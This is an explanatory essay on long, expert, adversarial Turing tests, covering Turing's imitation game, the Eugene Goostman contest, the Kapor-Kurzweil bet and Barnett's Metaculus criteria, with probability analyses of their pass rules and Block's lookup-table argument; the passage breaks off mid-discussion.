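# Long Turing tests with expert, adversarial judges as a measure of general machine capability

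## The Turing test and how it has been run

The Turing test compares a machine with people through typed conversation. A judge exchanges messages with unseen candidates, any of whom may be a computer program, and then says which are human. If judges cannot tell the program from the people, the program passes. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950. Most of the versions people have run last a few minutes and use judges with no special knowledge of machines. A much harder version would last for hours and use judges who know how AI systems fail and try to identify the machine. Its supporters think a machine could pass only with general capability, meaning competence across roughly the full range of mental tasks people can do. Much of the argument about that claim appeals to Turing, but he settled less than people tend to think.

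### Turing's game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a party game. A judge (the "interrogator") sits apart from a man and a woman, knows them only as X and Y, and sends them typed questions to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the judge, while the woman tries to help, probably by telling the truth. Insisting that she is the woman doesn't help, since the man can type the same thing. Turing then asked whether the judge would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

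The remaining human player is the foil, the person the judge compares with the machine. The foil need not be a woman. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, counted four pairings in Turing's paper, including a machine against a man and a machine against another machine. Modern tests usually leave out gender and ask the judge which of the two is human.

Typing hides the candidate's voice and body, which Turing wanted to exclude. The judge can ask about almost anything. Turing's sample questions include requests for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a chess move, and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. His imagined candidate takes half a minute over the sum and gets it wrong by a hundred. Candidates may boast about their strength or heroism, but the judge cannot demand a practical demonstration, so the game does not test anything they might do away from the keyboard.

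Turing also conceded that the odds favour the human, since a machine might think very differently from us and lose for that reason alone. He called this objection "a very strong one" and answered only that we need not worry about it if a machine does play well. We therefore learn less from a machine's failure than from its success.

In January 1952 the BBC broadcast *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, a discussion between Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. Turing described a test in which a jury questions a single candidate, who may be a person or a machine. This is a two-party test, unlike the three-party game of 1950, in which one judge questions a human and a machine at the same time.

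The meaning of a machine's score depends on whether the test has two parties or three. In a three-party test the judge knows that exactly one candidate is human, so the natural measure is the machine's win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human, and guessing would give a rate of 50%. A two-party test has no fixed baseline, because a suspicious judge may call nearly everyone a machine and a trusting one may call nearly everything human, so a machine's score means little until we know how real people score with the same judges. The three-party test also lets the judge compare both candidates' answers to the same question. Warwick and Shah (2015), in *Can machines think?*, cite earlier trials in which the three-party test was harder for machines, and Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, also treat it as the more rigorous of the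 two.

### Seventy per cent after five minutes

In his 1950 paper, Turing expected that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an "average interrogator" would have at most a 70% chance of making a correct identification after five minutes of questioning. This means the machine would fool at least 30% of judges. The prediction has caused a lot of confusion, and some organisers have since used 30% as the pass mark.

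Turing's 70% figure was a forecast about the state of computing around the year 2000. His criterion for the test comes earlier in the paper, where he compares two versions of the game. The judge should be wrong as often when a machine plays as when the players are a man and a woman. Temtsin and colleagues score the test that way. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber uses a simpler standard, under which judges must do no better than chance, but agrees that the 70% figure was only a forecast. In *No, the Turing Test has not been passed*, Shieber (2014) points out that holding judges to 70% accuracy after a short chat is much easier than holding them to 50% after an open-ended one. Shieber adds that ELIZA, a program that played a psychotherapist by repeating users' own words with the pronouns changed, had arguably met the easier target in the 1960s.

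In the 1952 broadcast, Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred, as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. He expected the five-minute result by 2000 and a real pass after 2050, so he cannot have thought they were the same achievement. The philosopher Jack Copeland made this argument in a HuffPost UK article, *Why Eugene Goostman Did Not Pass the Turing Test*.

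Turing did not say how long the test should last. Warwick and Shah treat five minutes as part of Turing's wording and kept their tests to it, while Temtsin and colleagues hold that he set no duration. The text favours the second reading, because the five minutes appear in Turing's forecast rather than in his description of the test. He also did not say how many judges a fair trial needs, or how skilled the human foil should be at helping them.

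Turing was more definite about the skill of the judges and, unlike the people who now want expert tests, he preferred non-experts. His 1950 forecast concerns an "average" judge, and in 1952 he added that members of the jury "should not be expert about machines". Copeland takes this as a precaution against biasing the test. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) finds two further reasons. The first is cultural, since a pass judged by ordinary people also marks the moment when the public has changed its mind about machines. The second comes from a 1948 report, in which Turing observed that we feel "little temptation to imagine intelligence" in a thing whose behaviour we can explain and predict. Experts can explain more, so they may deny intelligence to a machine just because they know how it works.

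That worry remains when a test reverses Turing's instruction. An expert may recognise a program by some habit of phrasing, without finding anything it can't do. But an expert also knows where to look for real gaps in its abilities, which an average judge mostly doesn't.

### The Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

ELIZA did much to establish the habit of running the test as a short public contest. Its author, Joseph Weizenbaum, described it in 1966 as a "striking form of Turing's test". According to Gonçalves, Turing had asked whether a machine could learn enough to hold its own in conversation, but Weizenbaum wanted to know how little machinery it takes before people credit a program with intelligence.

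The entrepreneur Hugh Loebner founded the Loebner Prize, which ran every year from 1991 to 2019 and mostly attracted programs like Weizenbaum's. The best entrant each year won a bronze medal and, usually, a few thousand dollars. Nobody won the $25,000 silver medal, which required a program to fool half the judges in a three-party test, or the $100,000 gold medal, which required it to pass a version that went beyond text. Conversations lasted between 5 and 25 minutes depending on the year, and in the early contests each entrant could limit the conversation to a single topic. PC Therapist won the first three contests. Its topic in 1991 was "whimsical conversation", which made it hard for judges to count non sequiturs against it.

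Researchers disliked the prize almost from the beginning. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, argued that it had no clear purpose and that its design ruled out any useful result. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, urged Loebner in 1995 to "revoke his stupid prize". The last contest no longer compared programs with people. Visitors chatted with programs they knew to be programs, and a chatbot called Mitsuku won for the fifth time (Swansea University, *Mitsuku wins 2019 Loebner Prize and Best Overall Chatbot at AISB X*, 2019).

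The most famous short test, held outside the Loebner series, was a two-day contest that the University of Reading ran at the Royal Society in London in June 2014. The university announced in *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) that Eugene Goostman had become the first program to pass the Turing test. Its developers had given it the character of a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine. One of them, Vladimir Veselov, said that at this age it is "perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything".

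Thirty judges each held five rounds of conversation. In each round, a judge had five minutes to question one person and one of five programs, side by side on a screen. Each judge questioned Goostman once, and 10 of the 30 failed to identify it as a program, which is the 33% reported in headlines. The runner-up, Elbot, scored 27%.

Warwick and Shah, who organised the event, printed all ten of those transcripts with the judges' verdicts, which are much weaker than the announcement implied. Judges could mark each candidate as human, machine or unsure. Six of the ten marked Goostman as human and four were unsure. Of those six, four also marked the person as human, even though the organisers had told everyone that each pair contained one person and one machine. Only two judges out of thirty marked Goostman as the human and the person as the machine. That would be a win rate of about 7%, compared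 with 50% by chance. The comparison is rough because judges did not have to choose between the two, but it gives an idea of how far the program was from being indistinguishable from a person.

The conditions also helped Goostman. The five minutes covered both conversations, and one of the judges, the computer scientist Luke Hunsberger, estimated for Shieber that a judge averaged only four or five exchanges with each candidate. The organisers asked the foils to be themselves and offered them no incentive to do more, whereas Turing's foil is supposed to help the judge. Goostman also used up turns by changing the subject and asking where the judge came from.

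One of the six judges who took Goostman for a human was, according to Warwick and Shah, an expert on robotics who knew what machine conversation looks like. This judge spent the session asking both candidates about their height, weight, sex and age. Shieber quotes a chat in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked Goostman harder questions. When Aaronson asked whether a shoebox is bigger than Mount Everest, the program replied that it couldn't choose right now. It put the number of legs on a camel at "something between 2 and 4", and gave the same answer for an ant. Aaronson knew from the outset that he was talking to a program, so this isn't a fair comparison, but the two cases suggest that expertise helps a judge little unless the judge uses it to probe for weaknesses.

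### Why Kurzweil did not claim the money

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029, with $20,000 going to a charity of the winner's choice. The rules of their bet were far stricter than those of the Reading test. After the Reading announcement, people around the world congratulated Kurzweil, but he turned the congratulations down.

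Kurzweil (2014), in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*, objected that five minutes is short enough for a program to fool naive judges. He also objected that having the program pose as a child with limited English in effect restricted the conversation, although the organisers said that questions were unrestricted. When he tried the program himself, it kept asking where he lived after he had told it, and it gave the same reply, word for word, to two different arithmetic questions about marbles.

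Turing may have allowed a character like Goostman's. In 1952 he said that the machine may use "all sorts of tricks", and Proudfoot takes this to include pretending to be a foreigner with a limited grasp of the local culture (while agreeing that Goostman did not pass). But without some limit on disguise the test becomes trivial. Joseph Bonneau, then a fellow at Princeton, told Knibbs, in *Did someone win $20,000 over a 12-year-old bet*, that a program could equally well pose as someone who speaks only Bengali to judges who speak only English. Such a disguise removes the evidence a judge would need. More time would have hurt Goostman, whose memory failed within a dozen questions, but it would not help judges against a candidate that can refuse every question in character. A serious test therefore needs rules about who the machine may pretend to be.

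### Did Turing mean anyone to run it?

Gonçalves thinks the whole tradition of running Turing tests rests on a misreading, because the imitation game was a thought experiment that Turing used to argue with critics, not a benchmark for building or ranking machines. Part of the evidence is the structure of the 1950 paper. The proposal of the game takes up a little over three of its 28 pages, while objections and the prospects for machines that learn take up more than 18. The players also change from one passage to the next, which would be careless in a protocol but is a normal way to vary the conditions of a thought experiment. Gonçalves adds that the demand for conversation came from Turing's opponents. Turing had been content with chess as a testing ground until Jefferson and the philosopher Michael Polanyi insisted on mastery of language in 1949.

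In answer to the suggestion of trying the experiment straight away, Turing wrote that the question was "whether there are imaginable computers which would do well". In a lecture in the early 1950s, he called it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's training to produce an intended result. Gonçalves infers that a machine built specially for the game does not qualify, and therefore that nobody had yet seen a practical Turing test.

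But Turing also wrote that the only satisfactory way to support his forecast was to wait until the end of the century and "then doing the experiment described". Gonçalves reads "experiment" as a metaphor for the arrival of learning machines. That seems possible, but the literal meaning is that someone would eventually run the test with judges and count their verdicts. Temtsin and colleagues read it literally and treat Turing's paper as a set of instructions that experimenters should follow exactly.

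Turing's text probably can't settle whether he meant anyone to hold the test, and the answer matters little here because a test can be informative either way. He prescribed neither five minutes nor a 30% pass mark, and he asked for judges who were not experts. A harder version therefore can't rest on his authority and has to be justified by what it can detect.

The harder version is a long expert test, in which judges who know how AI systems fail try to expose the machine in a conversation of at least two hours. The test is adversarial if the judges and the foils do everything they can to make the machine fail. These changes address problems at the Royal Society, where the conversations were short, the foils had no reason to try hard, and even an expert made small talk. The harder test is more difficult to pass by evasion, but it may still measure how human a machine sounds rather than its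 general capability.

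## Written rules for a long test with determined judges

Turing left most of the rules of his test open, as a critic in The New Atlantis complained. Two sets of written rules fill those gaps for a test that lasts hours. Kapor and Kurzweil agreed on one set in 2002 to settle their bet. Matthew Barnett, who writes forecasting questions about AI, wrote the other for Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The two designs look alike in outline, but a machine that no judge could tell from a person would fail a single trial almost half the time under the bet's rules and only rarely under Barnett's.

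### The terms of the bet

The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that encourages long-term thinking, administers the bet. According to *Bet 1*, which prints both men's arguments, the $20,000 goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. Kurzweil recalled that the rules took months to negotiate and that even "machine" and "human" were hard to define.

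In *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), Kapor and Kurzweil define a computer as any nonbiological intelligence. It may contain simulated neurons but no living ones, and no person may be part of it. A human is a biological person, as people understood the term in 2001, with no genetic enhancement and no help from machine intelligence, whether from a brain implant or an external computer. The judges and everyone else involved must be human in this sense. Read literally, the definition might exclude anybody who has ever learned something from a computer, so Kapor and Kurzweil presumably meant that nobody gets such help during the test. Even on that reading, a judge can't search the web to check a candidate's story or ask a language model what to try next. In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) would instead let both the human and the machine candidates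 use the internet and even other AIs.

A committee of three people runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor, or their nominees, take two of the seats and choose the third member together. If they can't agree, Long Now picks someone to represent a "middle ground" position. The committee appoints the judges and foils, chooses the equipment, writes everyone's instructions and tries to prevent cheating. Kapor and Kurzweil can amend the general rules by agreement, and the committee can do so if either man is unavailable, but only where a rule turns out to be inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out, or at odds with Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence.

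A test session consists of at least three trials. In each trial, three judges interview four candidates: one computer and three foils whom the judges don't know, either personally or by reputation. Every judge spends two hours with every candidate, whereas judges at the Royal Society had five minutes for each pair of candidates. Each judge therefore spends eight hours interviewing, for a total of 24 hours per trial, and the computer is interviewed for six of those hours. A full session includes at least 72 hours of interviews, 18 of them with the computer.

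The interviews use text only, in the style of instant messaging in 2001. The foils' instructions are to respond "in as human a way as possible", and the computer aims to do the same. No candidate has to tell the truth, and all of them may invent a life history, which the computer can hardly avoid doing. In his argument for the bet, Kurzweil says that having to invent a life makes the machine's task somewhat harder than the foils', because people can draw on their own lives, and most people could not keep a fictional one credible and consistent. But a foil who also makes things up loses that advantage.

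Kapor and Kurzweil's general rules also put no limit on the character a machine may adopt, so they would allow a disguise like Goostman's, although the committee could forbid it in its instructions. The scoring gives some protection, since a judge who has spent two hours getting evasive answers from one candidate can rank it below the three who talked freely.

### Verdicts and rankings

After the interviews, each judge labels every candidate human or machine, then ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer has to meet one condition on the labels and another on the rankings.

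The verdict condition requires at least two of the three judges to label the computer human. The ranking condition requires the computer's median rank, the middle of the three ranks it receives, to be at least as high as that of two of the three foils. Suppose two judges rank the computer second from bottom (rank 2) and the other ranks it last (rank 1), giving it a median of 2. It may well have fooled two judges, but if two of the foils have medians of 3 and 4, it has matched or beaten at most one foil and fails the trial.

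The ranking condition fixes a weakness in the verdict condition. The terms don't require a judge to label exactly one candidate a machine, so a trusting judge could label all four human. As in two-party tests, we would then learn more about the judge than about the computer from the verdict alone. Ranking requires judges to compare the candidates, so a computer can't do well just because the judges are generous.

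There is no such fix when judges are too suspicious. A panel that labels all four candidates machines fails the computer even if it ranks the computer as the most human. This could matter more as AI improves. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen report that judges in their test often mistook real people for machines. They suggest that judges make this mistake more often as their confidence in AI grows. A committee could avoid the problem by telling judges that exactly one of the four candidates is a computer and asking them to identify it.

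### What Kapor and Kurzweil left open

The rules specify how many judges there are and how long they have, but do not require them to be experts on anything. The committee picks them "using its best judgment". Kapor and Kurzweil both seem to have had capable judges in mind. In *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), Kapor imagines the machine facing "a smart judge bent on exposing it", and Kurzweil assumes in his argument that the judge is "competent", but the rules include neither word. They tell the committee to follow Turing's 1950 paper as best it can, and Turing's forecast was about an average judge. A committee that took this seriously could choose three intelligent people with no knowledge of AI. Whether the long test is also an expert one therefore depends on which three judges the committee picks, and it does not have to pick them until the session takes place.

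The other large gap is that a session needs at least three trials, but there is no rule for combining their results. Requiring success in a majority of trials seems the more natural reading, though a strict committee might demand success in all of them. One could also argue that a single success is enough, since Kapor and Kurzweil define both conditions for a single set of interviews, but then it would be odd to insist on three trials. It is also unclear whether each trial gets new judges, which affects how much a second or third trial adds.

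Kurzweil, any committee member or Long Now can call a session before the final one in 2029. Kurzweil or a committee member who calls an early session has to raise the money for it, and Long Now need not conduct more than two of these early sessions. Kurzweil wins the bet against Kapor if a computer passes at any point before the end of 2029.

### Barnett's "long, informed, adversarial" test

Barnett asked Metaculus forecasters about the bet in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020). In October 2025, they gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance. For a separate question, Barnett wrote his own definition and posted it in full in the comments on *The problem with the current state of AGI definitions*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about what should count as artificial general intelligence.

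Barnett calls a test long if the AI communicates with judges for at least two consecutive hours. It is informed if every judge and every foil has an expert-level understanding of current AI and how it fails. It is adversarial if the judges do their best to unmask the machine and the foils do their best to show that they are human. The judges and foils are one team, and they all fail if the machine passes. The test can use any medium, including voice or images, as long as the candidates can also use natural language.

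The biggest change from the bet is what Barnett asks of the foils. In the bet, a foil only has to act human, which people do without trying and may do dully. A foil who knows where AI systems break down can also offer the judge something a machine would struggle to produce. Rahimov and colleagues addressed the same problem in their own experiment by paying the judge and the foil a bonus if the judge picked out the AI. They also gave each of them a short quiz beforehand to screen out anyone who hadn't understood the instructions.

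The robotics expert who took Goostman for a person showed that expertise about AI is not quite the same as skill in detecting it. One commenter on the LessWrong essay wanted judges with a good record in earlier Turing tests, and wanted to give them more than two hours. The test Andrew Ng proposes in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) would run for several days. Kapor and Kurzweil give every judge two hours with every candidate. Barnett words the time requirement more loosely, asking for two consecutive hours of communication "with judges", which a panel could conceivably divide among its members.

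To pass, the AI needs at least half of the judges to rate it as more human than at least 20% of the foils. In Barnett's example with five foils, 20% is one person, so the AI passes if at least half of the judges name a human as their best guess for the impostor.

| | Kapor and Kurzweil's bet | Barnett's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Three; no expertise needed | Any number; all experts on AI and its failures |
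| Foils | Three, unknown to the judges | Any number; as expert as the judges |
| Time | Two hours per judge with each candidate | At least two consecutive hours with the judges |
| Medium | Text | Any, if it includes natural language |
| The foils' task | Respond in as human a way as possible | Prove they are human and help make the AI fail |
| Computer help for judges and foils | None | No rule |
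| Invented life histories | Open to every candidate | No rule |
| Pass mark | At least two of three judges fooled, and a median rank at least equal to that of two foils | At least half the judges rate the AI above at least 20% of the foils |
| Repetition | At least three trials per session; no rule for combining them | One passed test is enough |
| Final say | Three-member committee | Metaculus administrators |

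Barnett's question resolves when someone publishes a credible account of an AI passing the test. Metaculus administrators decide whether the test was well designed and try to exclude cheating, conflicts of interest and participants who broke the rules. Failed tests don't count against the AI, however many there are.

### How often would a perfect imitator pass?

It is hard to tell from the wording alone how demanding these pass marks are. One way to find out is to imagine a machine that nobody can distinguish from a human, however long they question it. Judges would have no basis for ranking the candidates, so suppose each judge ranks them at random, independently of the other judges, and labels only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine.

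In one trial of the bet, the computer is equally likely to get rank 1, 2, 3 or 4 from each judge. It fools a judge unless that judge ranks it last, so it fools each judge with probability 3/4. It fools exactly two of the three judges with probability 3 × (3/4)² × (1/4) = 27/64, and all three with probability (3/4)³, also 27/64. It therefore meets the verdict condition with probability 54/64, or about 84%.

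The ranking condition is harder to work out, but splitting the ranks into an upper half (3 and 4) and a lower half (1 and 2) helps.

Half the time, at least two judges rank the computer 3 or 4, so its median is 3 or 4. In this case it always passes. It meets the verdict condition because at least two judges ranked it above last. A foil could only have a higher median by getting rank 4 from at least two judges, and since there are only three rank 4s, at most one foil can do this. The computer therefore matches or beats the other two. This case contributes 32/64 to the probability of passing.

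The computer can also pass with a median of 2. Two foils must then have medians of 2 or less, which means that each of them got at most one upper-half rank. The three judges give six upper-half ranks in all. The remaining foil can get at most three and the two low-scoring foils at most one each, so the computer must have the sixth. This means that one foil got an upper-half rank from every judge and the other three candidates got one each. There are three ways to choose the popular foil and six ways to distribute the other three upper-half ranks, which makes 18 arrangements. Each judge can choose the upper pair in six ways, so there are 6³ = 216 possible arrangements, and the probability is 18/216 = 1/12. The two judges who put the computer in the lower half must also not both have put it last, which has probability 3/4. The probability of passing this way is therefore 1/12 × 3/4 = 1/16,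 or 4/64.

If the computer's median is 1, it has failed to fool two judges and can't pass. Adding the two successful cases gives 32/64 + 4/64 = 36/64 = 9/16, or about 56%.

The computer's chance of passing depends heavily on the missing rule for combining trials. Assuming the three trials are independent, the chance is 1 − (7/16)³, or about 92%, if one success is enough. It is 3 × (9/16)² × (7/16) + (9/16)³, or about 59%, if the computer needs at least two successes, and (9/16)³, or about 18%, if it needs all three.

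Under Barnett's rule, five foils make six candidates, and a judge rates the AI above at least one foil unless the AI comes last, which happens one time in six. With three judges, "at least half" means at least two, so the probability of a pass is 3 × (5/6)² × (1/6) + (5/6)³ = 200/216, or about 93%.

A good rule should pass a perfect imitator but fail a machine that judges can recognise. Suppose instead that each judge has an even chance of spotting the machine. A judge who spots it ranks it last and labels it as the machine, and a judge who doesn't places it at random among the other positions. A judge who guessed would rank it last a quarter of the time in the bet and a sixth of the time in Barnett's test with five foils, so these judges do better than chance. The same kind of calculation for this machine gives the right-hand column.

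| Rule | Perfect imitator passes | Machine that each judge spots half the time passes |
|---|---|---|
| Bet, one trial | 56% | 30% |
| Bet, at least one of three trials | 92% | 66% |
| Bet, at least two of three trials | 59% | 22% |
| Bet, all three trials | 18% | 3% |
| Barnett, three judges and five foils | 93% | 50% |

None of the rules separates the two machines well. The rules that nearly always pass the perfect imitator also pass the detectable machine at least half the time. Requiring success in all three trials keeps out the detectable machine but also rejects the perfect imitator more than 80% of the time.

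### More judges would not fix the pass marks

The trouble comes partly from having only three judges and partly from where the pass marks are set. A bigger panel would fix only the first problem.

Under the bet's ranking condition, a fourth person sitting in the computer's seat would also fail 44% of the trials if the judges found all four people equally human. The computer must finish level with or above two of the three people, and four equally convincing candidates can't all finish in the top half, though ties help a little. If the committee appointed hundreds of judges (an odd number, to keep the medians simple) and required the computer to fool two thirds of them, a perfect imitator would almost certainly meet the verdict condition, but its chance of passing the trial would rise only from 56% to about 63%. To pass reliably, a machine has to seem more human than a typical human. Rahimov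 and colleagues think such a result points to a badly run test, because the best score that makes sense in a three-party test is 50%.

Barnett's pass mark is lenient. The AI passes if "at least 50% of judges" fail to single it out from among five foils, but judges who guessed would single it out only 17% of the time. In a three-party test, guessing gives a 50% baseline, which Jones and Bergen prefer to 30% as a pass mark. With a very large panel, a perfect imitator would pass Barnett's test almost every time, but so would a machine that 45% of the judges correctly picked out of the six candidates.

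The difficulty of Barnett's test also depends on the number of foils, which he leaves open. With three judges and a single foil, the perfect imitator's chance of passing drops from 93% to 50%, because two judges must now find it more convincing than the only other candidate. With five foils, each judge needs to find only one of them less convincing than the AI, so one awkward or tired person can be enough for the AI to pass. Requiring expert foils partly guards against this.

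Repeated attempts make any rule easier to pass. Suppose the bet requires success in two trials out of three, and Kurzweil's side gets two early sessions before the final one. If the sessions are independent, the perfect imitator has a 93% chance of passing at least one of them, and the machine that each judge spots half the time has a 52% chance. This affects Barnett's question more, since any number of organisations could run tests and only the first good result matters.

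All these figures assume that judges err independently. Real judges probably don't, especially experts who have read the same research and try the same questions. If they tend to miss the same flaws, we may learn little more from three judges than from one.

Long interviews take so much time that it is hard to have many judges. Suppose judges in a three-party test identify the machine 60% of the time, a modest edge over guessing. An organiser needs roughly 200 games to have an 80% chance of detecting that edge at the usual 5% significance level. If the two candidates in each game are interviewed for two hours each, that is 800 hours of interviews. The shortest session under the bet's rules takes 72 hours and produces nine verdicts on the computer.

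Statistical significance is a poor pass mark. If a machine passes whenever judges fail to do significantly better than chance, its developers can improve its chances by running fewer games. The commenter who wanted better judges made a similar complaint about another proposed test, saying that statistical significance "says more about the sample size than about the effect size". A better rule would set in advance how far above chance the judges can score while the machine still passes, and require enough games to rule out a larger edge.

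A small test can more easily show that judges can identify a machine than that they can't. Rahimov and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Restrepo Echavarría in which judges identified ChatGPT-4 in nine games out of ten, but consider ten games too few for a firm conclusion. With so few games, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. But guessing would produce nine correct answers only about 1% of the time, so the result is decent evidence that those judges could tell the difference. Similarly, the chance that all three judges in the bet would rank the computer last by luck is one in 64. A narrow pass would not show whether the same three judges could identify the machine half the time.

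## The case that a long expert test demands general intelligence

Suppose a machine passed a long expert test by such a wide margin, over so many trials, that nobody could put the result down to luck. Kurzweil thinks we should then credit it with human-level intelligence. With the right rules, he wrote in 2014, the test is "the right assessment of human-level intelligence in a machine". The best argument for that view has four premises:

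1. A judge can raise any subject that people can write about.
2. The machine's builders don't know the questions in advance, and there are far too many possible questions for them to prepare an answer to each.
3. A determined judge notices weak answers and follows them up.
4. The cheapest way to keep giving good answers for hours is to have the abilities that the judge is probing.

If all four premises hold, a machine that passes the test very probably has general capability. The argument depends most on the fourth. Supporters need to show only that building a convincing fake would take more resources than building a generally capable machine, not that faking is impossible.

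### How much one question can demand

Turing thought questions and answers were suitable for introducing "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". People can do a lot of mental work entirely by typing, so a judge can ask for a proof, a translation or a tactful letter to a landlord and inspect the result. For cooking or carpentry, the judge gets only a description. In *The Annotation Game*, a running commentary on Turing's paper, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2008) objects to the word "almost" for a similar reason, since people can do a good deal that they can't type.

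The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* traces back to René Descartes the idea that nobody could prepare a machine for every remark. In 1637, he argued that no machine could arrange words to answer whatever people said to it. He thought that reason works on any occasion, but that a machine needs a separate part for each thing it does, and that nobody could fit in enough parts.

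The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the test in a 1985 essay, *Can Machines Think?*, partly on the grounds that a single good question can draw on wide knowledge. He called Turing's version "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking" (quoted in Shieber 2007, *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*). The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example of the kind of question computer scientists have used to unmask chatbots. The judge tells the candidate that John Wilkes Booth shot Abraham Lincoln because he was defenceless, then asks who was defenceless. Grammar allows either man. To choose Lincoln, the candidate has to know something about why a gunman might prefer a victim who can't fight back. With "angry" in place of "defenceless", the answer would be Booth. Language models now answer such questions easily, so a judge who relied on familiar ones would learn little. This is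 one reason to want judges who know how current systems fail.

Follow-up questions are harder to prepare for than opening ones. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) points to a passage in which Turing compares his game to an oral examination, which examiners use to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In Turing's example, the student has written a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether a spring day would do as well, and the student answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests a winter's day, which would scan, but the student thinks nobody would like the comparison. The examiner replies that Christmas is a winter's day and that Dickens's Mr Pickwick surely wouldn't mind being compared to it. The student answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one.

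In a few lines the examiner moves from metre to manners, then to Dickens, and finally to what people mean by a general phrase. Each question depends on the answer before it. A student who had memorised a commentary on the poem would probably be lost by the time the examiner asked about Mr Pickwick.

A judge can demand only so much breadth, though, because people are ignorant of most things. If the foils know no organic chemistry, the machine can claim the same ignorance and lose nothing. Harnad accepts this and says the test concerns only "generic human capacities", the things more or less everyone can do. A judge therefore has to look for failures that no foil would share, such as misunderstanding a simple story. A pass would be evidence that the machine has the full range of ordinary human abilities, but not that it has a specialist's skill in every field. Barnett's rules raise the standard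 in one field, AI, because a machine posing as one of his expert foils has to know roughly what they know.

### Block's table of every conversation

A mindless method for answering any question would cast doubt on the fourth premise. The philosopher Ned Block described such a method in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

To prepare the machine for an hour-long test, a huge team of programmers would write out every conversation that two people could type in that time in which the second person's contributions all make sense. They might do this by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence from one of them. It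 repeats this until the hour is up.

The machine only matches text, yet it has a sensible response to whatever the judge types. Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that the programmers supplied all the intelligence on display. Block uses "intelligence" to mean thought or reason. The example is meant to show that whether something thinks depends partly on how it produces its behaviour, so no test of behaviour alone can define thinking.

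The computer scientist Drew McDermott questions whether the table is so stupid. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), he points out that programmers don't have to write the entries. If cognitive scientists had a working computer model of a human mind, an automatic procedure could convert it into a table by working out the model's response to every possible input. The table would then be the same program in a different form, optimised for speed but with a shorter life, and McDermott sees no quick way to show that the conversion removed the intelligence.

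This dispute matters less if we care about capability rather than thought. A complete table would converse as well as Aunt Bertha until the hour ran out, whether or not it was thinking. Producing its entries would have required someone or something with Aunt Bertha's abilities, so the table would store those abilities rather than remove the need for them. The organisers of a long test should worry more about a smaller table that is easier to produce but still good enough to fool the judges. Whether such a table is possible depends on how fast the table grows.

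### How big the table would be

Suppose the judge and the machine together type 40 words a minute, with six characters to a word including the space. Shieber uses the mathematician Claude Shannon's estimate that written English carries about one bit of information per character, which means the next character is on average roughly as hard to predict as a coin toss. There are then about 2ⁿ plausible passages of n characters, far fewer than the number of ways to type n characters at random.

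| Length of conversation | Words | Characters (and bits) | Plausible conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over a minute | 45 | 270 | 10⁸¹ |
| Five minutes | 200 | 1,200 | about 10³⁶⁰ |
| Two hours | 4,800 | 28,800 | about 10⁸⁷⁰⁰ |

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a table with one atom per conversation would run out of atoms after about 45 words.

Block mentions a smaller design, which arranges the conversations as a tree and stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say. The number of entries then grows only with the judge's words, so if the judge does half the typing, the exponents halve, to about 10¹⁸⁰ for five minutes and 10⁴³⁰⁰ for two hours. The tree has more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe after 90 words of conversation instead of 45.

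Block anticipated the objection about size, roughly estimating 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations for an hour's test, and replied that the machine only has to be logically possible. That is a fair reply to someone who defines intelligence as the ability to pass. But a long expert test is a practical measuring instrument, and only machines that can exist will ever take it.

Shieber's calculation allows for storage much denser than one entry per atom. The smallest distance that seems to make physical sense is about 10⁻³⁵ metres. Shieber supposes that every cube of that width in the universe holds one bit, and rounds the total up to 10²⁰⁰ bits. Since 10²⁰⁰ is about 2⁶⁷⁰, a complete table becomes impossible after about 670 characters, which Shieber converts to 140 words. People can speak that many words in under a minute, or type them in three and a half minutes at the rate assumed above. Even if the universe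 could hold 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much, the limit would rise only to about 800 words, or 20 minutes of typing.

Block had also suggested that infinitely divisible matter might store a table of any size in a space as small as a head. Shieber replies that this conflicts with current physics, where a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely its matter divides. By this limit, the universe can hold only about 10¹²⁰ bits.

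### From a few answers to an ability

The storage limit doesn't settle the argument, because a machine doesn't need a complete table to get through a particular conversation. A small file of answers is enough if the builders correctly guess which questions will come up.

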